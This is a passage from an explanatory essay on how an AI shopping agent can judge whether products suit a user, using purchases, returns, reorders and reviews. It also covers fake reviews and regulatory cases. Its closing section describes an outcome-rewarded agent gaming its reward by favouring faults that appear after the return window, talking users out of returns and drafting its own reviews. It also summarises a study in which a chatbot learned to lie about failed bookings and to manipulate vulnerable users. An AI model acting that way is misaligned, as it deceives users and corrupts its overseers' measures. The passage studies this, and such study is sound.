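The correct likelihood ratio for each of the agent's five reorders is 1, because the agent, like the host with the chips, buys more when the cupboard is empty, whether or not she likes the coffee. If the agent instead gave each reorder the ratio of 1.8 from the earlier example, its confidence that the coffee suits her would rise from 50% to roughly 95%.

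The simplest safeguard is to record who decided on each order. A reorder that the agent placed by itself should not count as evidence of what Ruth values. If she skips a delivery, asks for one early or changes the brand, she has made a decision that the agent can learn from. A notice before each order adds little evidence if she doesn't respond, since she may not have read it.

The agent can also prompt the kind of active choice that a replaced card forces. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose actively every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that services get from inattention. The agent could message Ruth twice a year to ask whether she still wants the coffee and offer one or two alternatives. If she doesn't answer, continuing to order a $14 bag is probably better than letting her run out, provided the agent doesn't treat her silence as evidence that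 she prefers the brand.

With her permission, the agent could occasionally send a different coffee and ask which she wants next, much as the hurricanes made households try another brand of water. Her answer would be better evidence of what she values than her previous six orders. The agent should make both coffees equally easy to choose. If the old one comes back unless she objects, her next order will again depend on the default.

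## Combining the signals and filling in missing outcomes

An agent that can see Ruth's orders, refunds and reorders must combine them into one judgement of whether a product suits her. It can use likelihood ratios to update that judgement one record at a time. Products with no outcome are harder to handle, and they make up nearly everything on sale for any one shopper.

### From mixed records to one estimate

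Suppose Ruth buys a face cream from a sponsored slot, and the agent starts from even odds that the cream suits her skin. The agent then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each new record. The figures in the table are invented.

| Record | Probability if it suits her | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it suits her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
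| Bought from the sponsored slot | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Bought, then returned | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Bought, then kept | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 60% |
| Kept, then bought again unprompted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 86% |
| Kept, then reordered automatically | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 65% |

The purchase raises the odds from 1 to 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or 56%. The increase is small because people the cream doesn't suit are almost as likely to buy it from the paid slot as people it does suit. If Ruth had picked the cream after comparing ten on a page with no paid slots, the ratio might have been 3, and the estimate would have risen to 75%. The agent can give each purchase a ratio that reflects how she came to make it, so it doesn't have to decide whether to trust choices in general.

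A return then lowers the estimate by about 40 percentage points, while keeping the cream raises it by only 4 or 5. The automatic reorder in the last row comes from a subscription that Ruth set up and could cancel. If the agent had placed the order on its own initiative, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 60%.

The agent also has to distinguish an event that didn't happen from one it couldn't see. If the shop doesn't share refund data, seeing no refund has a ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 56%.

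Ruth's own history is too short to supply these probabilities. The agent would need a group of shoppers who have said which products suited them, so that it could count how often each signal followed. It would need separate counts for different return policies and kinds of goods.

### Signals that repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the cream suits Ruth. People who bought from the slot would have to be as likely as other buyers to keep or reorder the cream, both among those it suits and among those it doesn't.

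Suppose the shop makes customers send a message before it accepts a return. If the agent counts the message as a separate complaint with a ratio of 0.15, its estimate drops from 16% to below 3%. The estimate should stay at 16%, because a message that comes with every return adds no evidence beyond the return itself.

In this case the agent is merely overconfident, but it can also be misled when the signals share a cause unrelated to the product. Someone who hates errands may buy the first product listed, keep whatever arrives and let subscriptions renew. The agent would count these as three signs of satisfaction, though all three come from avoiding errands. Pooled outcomes overlap too, because when a headband pinches, the same buyers lower its star average and raise its return rate.

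One remedy is to treat records that usually occur together as a single signal. Another is to estimate each step given the steps before it, which needs no independence assumption. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, do this for Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba:

P(bought and not refunded) = P(bought) × (1 − P(refunded, given bought))

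where every probability is for someone who has clicked on the item. They also trained a version that predicted the left-hand side directly. It ranked items almost as well, but overestimated the number of unrefunded purchases by 24%, compared with 4% for the two-step version. Their explanation is that the direct version gives the same label to people who never bought the item and people who bought it and got a refund.

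### Products with no outcome

An estimate of 86% means the cream probably suits Ruth. But as with her headphones, her outcomes can't show whether the cream in the second slot would have suited her better. Even a hundred successful purchases couldn't show whether a product nobody offered her would have been better.

The same gap can affect how an agent judges shopping platforms. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a simulation in which a shopping agent compares a platform's claims before a purchase with the user's private review afterwards, then updates its record of how reliable that platform's claims are. The agent updates this record only for the platform that made the sale, so if it wrongly distrusts another platform, it may never buy there and discover the mistake.

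Missing outcomes can also make the worse of two systems look better. People mostly watch and rate films they like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, imitated this habit by hiding about 95% of a complete set of film ratings, then scored several deliberately flawed predictors on the rest. One predictor gave five stars to many films that deserved one, and another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. Few of the remaining ratings were one-star, so most of the first predictor's errors went uncounted and it scored better than the second.

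| Average error, in stars | Mistakes on one-star films | Mistakes on four-star films |
|---|---|---|
| True error, all ratings | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Error on visible ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Error on visible ratings, weighted | 0.102 | 0.026 |

On the visible ratings, the second predictor seemed about sixteen times worse than the first, when it was really about four times better.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

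The weighting in the last row divides each visible result by its probability of being visible. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle, half of them through a paid slot, and the agent asks them all whether they are happy with it.

| How they found the kettle | Buyers | Happy | Chance of answering | Answers | Happy answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 500 | 400 | 40% | 200 | 160 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 |
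| Paid slot | 500 | 250 | 10% | 50 | 25 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |

Of the 250 buyers who answered, 185 are happy, or 74%. The weighted count is 160 × 2.5 + 25 × 10 = 650 happy buyers out of 1,000, or 65%, which is correct.

This method makes the estimate less stable. If three of the happy slot buyers had answered differently, the result would fall by 3 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for three of the others. Schnabel and colleagues prove a limit on the likely error, and this limit grows as the chances of answering become more uneven. For the kettle, it is about 1.6 times as large as it would be if every buyer had a 25% chance of answering, although the expected number of answers is the same.

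Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of buyers often helps. If only 40 slot buyers happened to answer, half of them happy, the plain method would give 60%. The weights would add up to 900, so the adjusted method would give 600 / 900, or 67%, which is closer to the truth. The adjusted method is slightly biased, but its estimates vary less.

The method depends on correct probabilities, which the researchers set themselves in the film test but a shopping agent would have to estimate. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) reports that such estimates are often poorly calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 10% chance of being observed aren't observed 10% of the time, and that recalibrating them reduces the bias. Calibration won't help if the agent has left out something important. For example, if happy slot buyers answer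 more readily than unhappy ones, a single weight for the whole group can't correct for the difference.

### Modelling the silence, or putting limits on it

A selection model estimates two things together, whether an outcome gets recorded and what that outcome is. The best-known version comes from James Heckman, whose work on habit and taste also bears on repeat purchases. In simple form,

average of recorded outcomes = average for everyone + *ρσλ*

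where *ρ* is the correlation between the unobserved reasons for answering and those for liking the product, *σ* is the spread of the outcomes that the observed facts don't explain, and *λ* is a correction that grows as the share who answer shrinks. To estimate this reliably, the agent needs something that changes whether people answer without changing how much they like the product. The Korean clothing shop's review requests came close to this, since the shop sent them only until its monthly quota of free messages ran out.

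Suppose the agent sends a reminder to a random half of a toaster's buyers. Without the reminder, 10 in 100 answer and 9 of them are happy. With it, 40 in 100 answer and 28 are happy. The reminder brought in 30 more answers per 100 buyers, of which 19 were happy, or 63%. Satisfaction falls as more reluctant people reply, which suggests the 60 who still haven't answered are even less happy. Heckman's model extends this trend to everyone by assuming the unobserved reasons follow a bell curve. If they don't, its estimate may be badly wrong, and the problem may not be visible from the replies alone.

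The agent could instead work out the highest and lowest possible shares of happy buyers, given the answers. Of every 100 buyers who got the reminder, 28 are happy, 12 are unhappy and 60 are silent. The share of happy buyers is therefore between 28% and 88%, a range too wide to be much use. But if the silent buyers are no happier on average than the 30 who answered because of the reminder, at most 38 of them are happy, and the upper limit falls to 66%. A rival toaster with a lower limit of 70% would then be the safer recommendation.

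### Offering variety and asking

Weighting can't correct for a product that Ruth had no chance of being offered, because the weight would be one divided by zero. The agent has to offer the product to someone.

The agent can do this while still using what it has learned. In Thompson sampling, it draws a plausible value for each product from its current beliefs and recommends the product with the highest draw. If those beliefs give a product a 20% chance of being the best, the agent recommends it about 20% of the time, and less often if its results are poor. The agent can also calculate how likely it was to offer each product, which it needs to weight later estimates. It still won't know how likely Ruth was to accept the offer, or to report what happened afterwards.

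An agent rewarded for successful suggestions has little reason to experiment. Sun points out that picking well is much easier among products someone has already bought, because there are few of them and the person likes most of them. An agent could therefore look accurate by recommending only those. Ruth can try an occasional $14 bag of unfamiliar coffee, but a $900 fridge is too expensive for an experiment. For expensive goods, the agent could vary its suggestions across many users, choosing only between models it expects to suit each user about equally.

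Asking Ruth can reveal what no purchase record contains, such as whether she would have preferred a lighter kettle if she had seen one. Recommenders outside shopping have begun to train on such answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, in which adding questionnaire answers to the training increased both watch time and reported satisfaction. However, people may not answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news platform that relies on surveys to learn about readers who leave few other signals. Its weekly surveys got very little response.

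A few answers can still be valuable if the agent chooses at random which purchases to ask about and gets replies for most of them. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the weights on a much larger, self-selected set. It notes that unbiased ratings are scarce because they are expensive. An agent that already talks to its users may be able to collect them more cheaply than a shop can.

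### Borrowing from similar shoppers

Ruth has few outcomes of her own, so the agent has to rely partly on other people's. A simple way to do this is to count the group's success rate as a fixed number of her own purchases. Suppose 60% of wool jumpers work out for shoppers like her, and the agent counts this as eight purchases. If she has bought two jumpers and liked both, the estimate for her next one is (2 + 0.6 × 8) / (2 + 8), or 68%. Once she has liked 18 out of 20, the estimate is 81%, and the group's rate affects it much less.

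Borrowing patterns from older items can make a large difference. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) built a system for Spotify that predicts which new podcasts people will keep listening to. In simulations, the system did well when it started with patterns learned from older podcasts. Without them, it did about as badly as a system that waited the full two months for each result.

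But recommenders steered the other shoppers too. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) reviews 135 papers on recommenders that take account of prices and profits, and notes that some of these systems push customers towards what is best for the company. If a retailer used such a system on the people most like Ruth, their orders lean towards high-margin products. Her agent could then pass that retailer's priorities on to her, even if it takes no money from sellers.

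Using other people's outcomes instead of their orders reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because steering also determines which products have outcomes. Suppose a sponsored pair of headphones has pleased 80 of 100 similar buyers, and an unadvertised pair has pleased 4 of 5. Both have an 80% success rate so far. If the agent adjusts each rate towards a 60% average, giving that average the weight of eight purchases, it estimates 79% for the sponsored pair and 68% for the other. The adjustment is reasonable for each pair on its own, but the sponsor still benefits because it paid for advertising that produced more evidence.

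To limit this, the agent could pool records from several shops with different advertisers and give more weight to buyers who found a product on their own. It could also offer the unadvertised pair to a few users who would be about as happy with either. Other buyers' reports of faults, such as broken zips, are safer to use than their tastes.

### Acting before the outcome is known

Agents often have to decide before a return window closes. Suppose Ruth wants a second tube of the face cream five days after the first arrived, and other buyers' records show that half of all returns have happened by then. The chance that she would already have returned it is 1.5% if the cream suits her and 10% if it doesn't. The ratio for not having returned it yet is 0.985 / 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the estimate that the cream suits her from 56% to 58%. The estimate will reach 60% only when the window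 closes, if she still hasn't returned it. Until then, it would make sense to buy one tube rather than the discounted pack of six.

Large recommenders face this problem with millions of purchases, because their models go out of date if they wait for complete results. Luo and colleagues update theirs continuously. Their system records a purchase as "not refunded" if no refund arrives within 15 minutes, and adds a second record if one arrives later. These extra records make the refund rate look too low. If 20 of 100 purchases end in a refund, half of them late, the system gets 10 early refunds, 90 records marked "not refunded" and 10 late refunds, so refunds make up 20 of 110 records, or 18%. The system corrects this by giving each refund a weight of 1.1 and each of the other records a weight of about 0.98, which brings the rate back to 20%. The weights depend on a forecast of how many refunds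 will be late, so a change in the return policy could make them wrong.

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, an agent can use early results to predict it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find podcasts that people would listen to on many of the 60 days after discovering them. Their system updates its forecast as each day's listening data comes in, and the forecast stays uncertain until the later days' data arrives. In a simulation with 200 podcasts, it did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days of listening immediately. A system that used only whether people came back on the second day did poorly and kept making serious mistakes.

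Early signals can even suggest the opposite of the final outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people will return to a platform. Several shallow signals, including clicks, were positive or negative predictors depending on how the study adjusted for each user's normal activity. An agent should therefore check any early signal against final outcomes before relying on it, and repeat the check for different kinds of products.

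### Recommenders trained on outcomes

Some large platforms already rank items partly by what happens after the sale. *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Alibaba system that predicts purchases that won't be refunded. In 11 days of data, 560 million clicks led to 3.75 million purchases and 610,000 refunds. A refund model trained only on purchases would have used less than 1% of the clicks, and buyers differ from people who click without buying. So the researchers trained the refund model on every click, to predict whether the person would both buy the item and get a refund. This improved the refund predictions, but the method can't show whether people who didn't buy an item would have returned it.

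At Airbnb, Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking*, trained a model on a year of bookings to predict which ones would lead guests or hosts to need help from customer support. Given one booking that needed help and one that didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk about 73% of the time. They then added a term to the ranking score:

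new score = old score + *α* log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the predicted chance of needing support and *α* sets how much it counts.

| Platform | Outcome | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2023 | Purchase without a refund | Live, 7 days | Rate of unrefunded purchases up 5.21% |
| Airbnb, 2025 | Booking that needs customer support | Live | Such bookings down 3.7%, host cancellations down 2.7% |
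| Spotify, 2025 | Listening over 60 days | Live, two months | Up by more than 50% per recommendation shown for recent podcasts; listening minutes up by over 10% for all podcasts |
| Taobao, 2026 | Purchase without a refund | Past data only | 81% of the possible improvement in ranking, against 69% for the best earlier method |

These results show that systems can learn from late and incomplete outcomes, but they are weaker evidence that outcomes make better targets than purchases. In Alibaba's live test, the older system also predicted unrefunded purchases, so the 5.21% measures better handling of missing and delayed data. Spotify's older system also aimed at 60-day listening, but it couldn't learn from anything people had discovered in the past 60 days. The live version did not deliberately experiment with unfamiliar podcasts.

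The Taobao figures come from clicks on advertisements, and the researchers deliberately included extra users who often get refunds. As a result, more than half of the purchases in the data ended in a refund, so that share is not an estimate of the normal rate. Their main test counted only refunds within three days of purchase, so it would have treated a purchase like Ruth's headphones as a success, even though she was still thinking of returning them weeks later.

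Platforms also decide how much of their own revenue to risk. At Airbnb, larger values of *α* prevented more problems but also reduced bookings, and the company chose a value that didn't hurt bookings overall. An independent agent could set *α* higher, since it loses nothing when Ruth decides not to book. In Spotify's test, people using the new system discovered slightly fewer podcasts but spent more time with those they found. A team that judged the system by first listens alone might have rejected it.

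### Weights by product type

The best signal depends on what people buy. A missing repeat purchase is more informative for dog food than for a computer. For clothing, the stated reason for a return matters more than the return itself, because many returns are about fit. *Incorporating Customer Reviews in Size and Fit Recommendation systems for Fashion E-Commerce* (2022) adds reviews to the order data because each customer makes too few purchases to learn from alone.

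*Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes an uncancelled booking as one of Airbnb's main measures of a successful search. But a guest may keep the booking and hate the stay. The measure is even weaker for flights. Travel agencies typically charge a fixed fee for ticket refunds (*Optimal Refund Mechanism with Consumer Learning*, 2024), so people may keep a ticket they no longer want.

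The choice should get more weight when Ruth compared the options carefully on a page that didn't steer her, or when the outcome depends mostly on luck, as in the two-signal model with a noisy outcome. It should also outweigh the outcome when she bought something for a reason that her later enjoyment doesn't measure. The table applies this to five kinds of product. Its rankings are judgements based on the evidence for each signal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

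| Product type | Signal that deserves most weight | When the choice should still prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | A return with a reason, with size kept separate from taste | She compared several styles herself, and the item was final sale or came back only because of its size |
| Groceries | Unprompted repeat purchases at the normal price | She chose on principle, such as fair trade, or needed the item for a single recipe |
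| Durables | Use over several months, with other buyers' reports of faults | She had a firm requirement, such as a width that fits her kitchen, or bought something to keep for emergencies |
| Travel | Her own answer to a short question after the trip | She weighed up location and full price, and the trip went badly because of the weather or illness |
| Subscriptions | Use, and active decisions such as entering a new card number | She recently chose the plan with the full price in view, or pays for protection she hopes not to need |

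## Manipulation by sellers, platforms, shoppers and the agent itself

Once shopping agents rely on outcomes, other people gain a reason to manipulate those outcomes. If agents ranked clothes by return rate, sellers could lower their rates by making better clothes, but also by making returns slower or refunding unhappy customers without recording a return. Sellers already buy reviews, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accused large retailers of hiding criticism and obstructing cancellations. An agent may also learn to distort the record if its developers reward it for purchases that seem to turn out well.

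### Bought reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where sellers recruit people to review their products on Amazon. In the spring and early summer of 2019, they found about 23 such groups a day. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but they soon reappeared.

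In a typical deal, the seller posts a picture of the product and asks a group member to find it on Amazon by searching for certain keywords, because a direct link might alert Amazon. The member buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. Many reviewers had not used the product or even opened it.

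A deal like this corrupts several signals. Amazon labels the review a verified purchase because the reviewer did buy the product. The order doesn't end in a return because the refund goes through PayPal. The keyword search makes it look as if the buyer found the product unaided, so an agent that trusts such buyers more would give this buyer extra weight.

In the weeks after sellers began buying reviews, the number of reviews their products received each week roughly doubled, rising by about seven, and their average rating rose by 0.08 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, but the higher search position lasted longer. The published paper, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), uses a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that buying reviews has a large effect on sales.

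When sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, with more of those reviews about product quality. The pattern was stronger for new products and those with few reviews. These results suggest that bought reviews did not come mainly from makers of good new products who needed a few reviews to get started. Such reviews might have done little harm, because later buyers would have been happy too.

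An agent can look for the same sequence, a burst of five-star reviews followed by a rise in one-star reviews. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, too late for someone shopping during the burst. If the agent keeps dated copies of review pages, it can check how many of a seller's older five-star reviews have disappeared and trust the newer ones less if many have.

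### What fake reviews cost, and who can spot them

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) uses a model of Amazon's marketplace to estimate what shoppers lose to fake reviews. The reviews lead people to buy worse products and let the median seller who uses them charge $0.23 more. The median product from an honest seller costs $0.06 less because its seller has to compete. The net loss to shoppers is about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, sellers who buy reviews sell 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer.

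*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger loss from an online experiment, about $0.12 for every dollar spent. The experiment measured only how fake reviews misled people about the products in front of them, whereas the 1% also allows for lower prices on honest products and for shoppers' general distrust of ratings. The larger figure is probably the better guide to what Ruth would lose on a page where fake reviews misled her.

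Shoppers surveyed by Gandhi and colleagues had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were bad at identifying which products had them. Reading the reviews didn't improve their accuracy. They were most suspicious of five-star averages, which are a poor sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews. A large number is one of the better signs of an honest rating, but it isn't reliable, since He and colleagues found that the sellers of many heavily reviewed products had bought more reviews.

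Software also has difficulty detecting fake reviews from their text. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck explains that fake reviewers are paid only if their reviews get past Amazon's filter, so they make them look authentic. Looking at who wrote the reviews may work better. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a test of this approach that was 93% accurate. But if one seller in ten cheats, and a test is right about 93% of cheating sellers and 93% of honest ones, about 40% of the sellers it flags will be honest. An agent should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further.

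AI makes convincing text almost free, but it lowers the cost of a verified review much less, because most of that cost is buying the product. The effect is likely to be largest on sites that accept reviews from people who haven't bought anything. An agent should therefore give a review little credit for being fluent and detailed, and more for evidence that its author paid for the product and kept using it.

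A marketplace has better data for finding fake reviews than any outsider, but it also earns money from the sales those reviews bring in. In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that Amazon would lose slightly if it eliminated fake reviews. In a later version, *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though they still find that its incentive to police them is limited. It is therefore uncertain whether removing fake reviews would raise or lower Amazon's revenue. In the short run, a platform seems to lose most when it removes them quietly, because sales fall without any gain in shoppers' trust.

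Better detection of fake reviews may not help everyone. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp) models fake reviews that blend in with real ones. In the model, raising awareness of fakes has opposite effects on shoppers who know about them and shoppers who don't. If agents learn to discount suspicious reviews, people who shop without an agent could be better or worse off.

### Rules against fake reviews

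An FTC rule against fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It covers AI-generated reviews that look like real customer feedback, and payment for reviews on condition that they are positive, according to Legal Reader's *Fake Reviews Are Now a Federal Offense*. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm KJK (2026). The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that the FTC first publicly enforced the rule in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. The FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

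In one of several cases that followed in 2026, the FTC accused Premium Home Service, an Illinois company that traded under scores of invented names, of making up five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones. A business with ten one-star and ten five-star reviews averages 3.0, and 60 invented five-star reviews would raise that to 4.5. The ten one-star reviews are still there, so an agent that reads them will be harder to fool than one that uses only the average.

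The FTC also acted against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helps children grow taller. The law firm Nelson Mullins says the allegations included rewards for five-star reviews and fake reviews by employees. In October, the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which offered to help victims of sexual blackmail. The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes an allegation that the company paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and photograph its paperwork in different places, as if it had done work there. Photographs are weak proof that a reviewer was a customer.

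The rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold them. In its case against GovAssist, which allegedly posed as a government passport service, the FTC didn't say who had produced the fake reviews and relied on a general ban on deception instead of the rule. Companies whose software could write fake reviews may face less risk than those that post them. The FTC cancelled an earlier settlement order against an AI company on the day it announced the warning letters, finding that the company wasn't responsible for any false reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

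In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. EU law has banned posting or commissioning false reviews since 2022, and traders who claim their reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check. These rules make faking reviews riskier, but an agent can't assume a review is genuine just because faking it would be illegal.

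### Hiding dissatisfaction

A seller can also improve its record by suppressing negative reviews. The FTC alleged that Digital Forensics gave some customers refunds only if they signed agreements that barred them from criticising it and forced them to take down negative reviews. The company allegedly sent other unhappy customers to imitation Better Business Bureau websites, where their reviews would never appear. Legal Reader suggests that offering a refund in exchange for removing a review can break the FTC's rule, but the legal position is less clear because the FTC included no claim about suppressed reviews in this lawsuit.

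Suppose Ruth posts a one-star review of a lamp, the seller offers her money back to delete it, and she accepts. The public can no longer tell that she wrote a review, but her agent can if it has access to her email. The agent should keep her complaint on record, because the refund settled the dispute but didn't improve the lamp.

A seller can also keep a return off the record by refunding the customer and letting her keep the item. Suppose 150 of 1,000 buyers ask to send a jacket back, and the seller tells 90 of them to keep it. The recorded return rate is then 6% instead of 15%. The seller may have a good reason, since return postage can cost more than the jacket is worth. An agent can avoid the error by also counting refunds made through the shop, but it won't see private payments like the ones reviewers received through PayPal.

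Retailers that publish their own reviews can choose which ones to show. In November 2026 the fast-fashion company Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it deceived US shoppers, without admitting liability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), the complaint alleged that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews with phrases such as "as pictured", but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening, which could delay or block them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews of items that customers had returned.

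That last practice, which leaves out reviews from people who returned the item, would mislead an agent that used reviews to check return rates. Suppose 80 people who kept a dress give it an average of 4.5 stars, and 20 who returned it give it an average of 2. The average across all 100 is 4.0, but shoppers see 4.5, and an outside agent usually can't see the return rate that would put that rating in context.

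Complaints go unrecorded when nobody answers them. Shein ships about a million packages to the US every day but had only five people to take calls from American customers, according to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*. ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews* reports that the proposed settlement, which a judge still has to approve, would require support by phone and in writing and give customers a week to object when Shein says it has resolved a complaint. If the settlement takes effect, recorded complaints may rise at first simply because more people can get through.

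### Making it hard to leave

Making a subscription hard to cancel makes unhappy customers look loyal. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership, alleging that Amazon enrolled people without their consent and then made it hard to cancel. The FTC said the option to buy something without joining was often harder to find. According to Vice's summary of the lawsuit, joining took one or two clicks, whereas cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The complaint alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler versions because they hurt profits (FTC, 2023).

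Vice also cites internal documents, received by the news outlet Insider, showing that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after the process began. Suppose 5% of a service's members had been cancelling each month. A 14% fall would reduce that to 4.3%, and after a year 59% of members would remain instead of 54%. An agent that counted renewals as satisfaction would conclude that members liked the service more, when it had only become harder to leave.

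Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion in September 2025. The FTC said $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion would go to refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted Prime enrolment or delayed cancellation. Amazon said that it and its executives had always followed the law (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, to replace one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and a simple way to cancel by the same method people used to sign up.

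Changes like these make renewals from different periods hard to compare, because cancellations may rise when leaving becomes easier, even if members value the service as much as before. The same subscription may also be easier to end in New York City than elsewhere, because a "Click to Cancel" rule took effect there on 1 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy. To spot an obstructed cancellation, an agent can check whether paying members still use the service, as it could with the gyms' door records.

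### Dishonest shoppers and rivals

Shoppers can also mislead an agent. Someone who buys a dress, wears it to a wedding and returns it as "didn't like it" may have liked it. Others return an old item in the new one's box, or falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. They want money or free use, but they also leave a false record of the product. If 15 of 100 buyers return a formal dress because they dislike it and another 15 return it after wearing it once, the return rate is 30%, twice what it would be if only those who disliked the dress had returned it.

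It's hard to measure how often shoppers wear a dress and then return it, because shops can't always tell a worn dress from one that was tried on carefully. Possible signs include returns at the very end of the window, returns after weekends and holidays, and an account that sends back nearly every expensive item. None of these proves dishonesty, since someone who orders three sizes also returns a lot. The agent can avoid most of the damage by comparing formal dresses only with other formal dresses and limiting how much any account can affect a product's score. If Ruth returns party clothes after every party, the agent might suggest renting them instead.

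A rival can most cheaply make a good product look bad when the product has few sales. Suppose a small maker has sold 100 lamps and 10 were returned. If a competitor arranges 20 more orders and returns them all, the return rate rises from 10% to 25%. Those 20 returns would barely change the rate for a lamp with 10,000 orders. So an agent should be slow to reject a product with few sales because of a few bad outcomes that arrive close together.

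Some sites accept reviews from people who haven't ordered the product. He et al. cite earlier research that found people rating clothes on a brand's website without having bought them. They also cite a study of Yelp in which suspected fake reviews were more common for restaurants with more close competitors. An agent can give more weight to complaints that match an order and a refund, though a rival with enough money can place orders and get refunds too.

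### When the agent is judged by outcomes

Suppose the company behind Ruth's agent rewards it whenever she keeps a purchase and says she is happy with it. The agent could earn more reward by choosing better products, but it could also do so in ways that don't help her, such as favouring products whose faults appear after the return window has closed.

| | Kettle A | Kettle B |
|---|---|---|
| Develops a fault within the 30-day return window | 4% | 1% |
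| Develops a fault within two years | 8% | 25% |

Most buyers would be better off with kettle A, but an agent that loses reward for each return would learn to choose kettle B. Training would reinforce whatever led to fewer returns, even if nobody programmed the agent to deceive Ruth and it had no plan to do so.

The agent could also talk Ruth out of a return. If it tells her that most headbands loosen after a few weeks, she may wait until it is too late to send the headphones back. The agent could be giving good advice or protecting its score, and the return rate would be the same either way. It could also describe every product a little less favourably than it deserves, so that Ruth is pleasantly surprised. In the model based on the California winery, lower expectations raised drinkers' satisfaction with the same good wine. If the agent drafts Ruth's review and she approves it without reading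 it closely, the agent is in effect evaluating its own work.

An early experiment shows that training can produce behaviour of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a small language model as the chatbot. It already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other models simulated the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated especially good and fewer like those rated especially bad.

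In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user really wanted to go, for example because of the weather. Discouraging a user from taking a trip after the booking has failed is quite similar to discouraging Ruth from making a return.

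The researchers varied how many users in a therapy-like setting would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a shopping agent did the same, it might argue only with customers who are easily talked out of returns. Its average conversation and average rating would still look fine.

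The remedies worked poorly. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned instead to steer users away from booking. Adding general safety examples, even up to 75% of the data, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An agent's explanation of why Ruth should keep the headphones is therefore poor evidence that she should.

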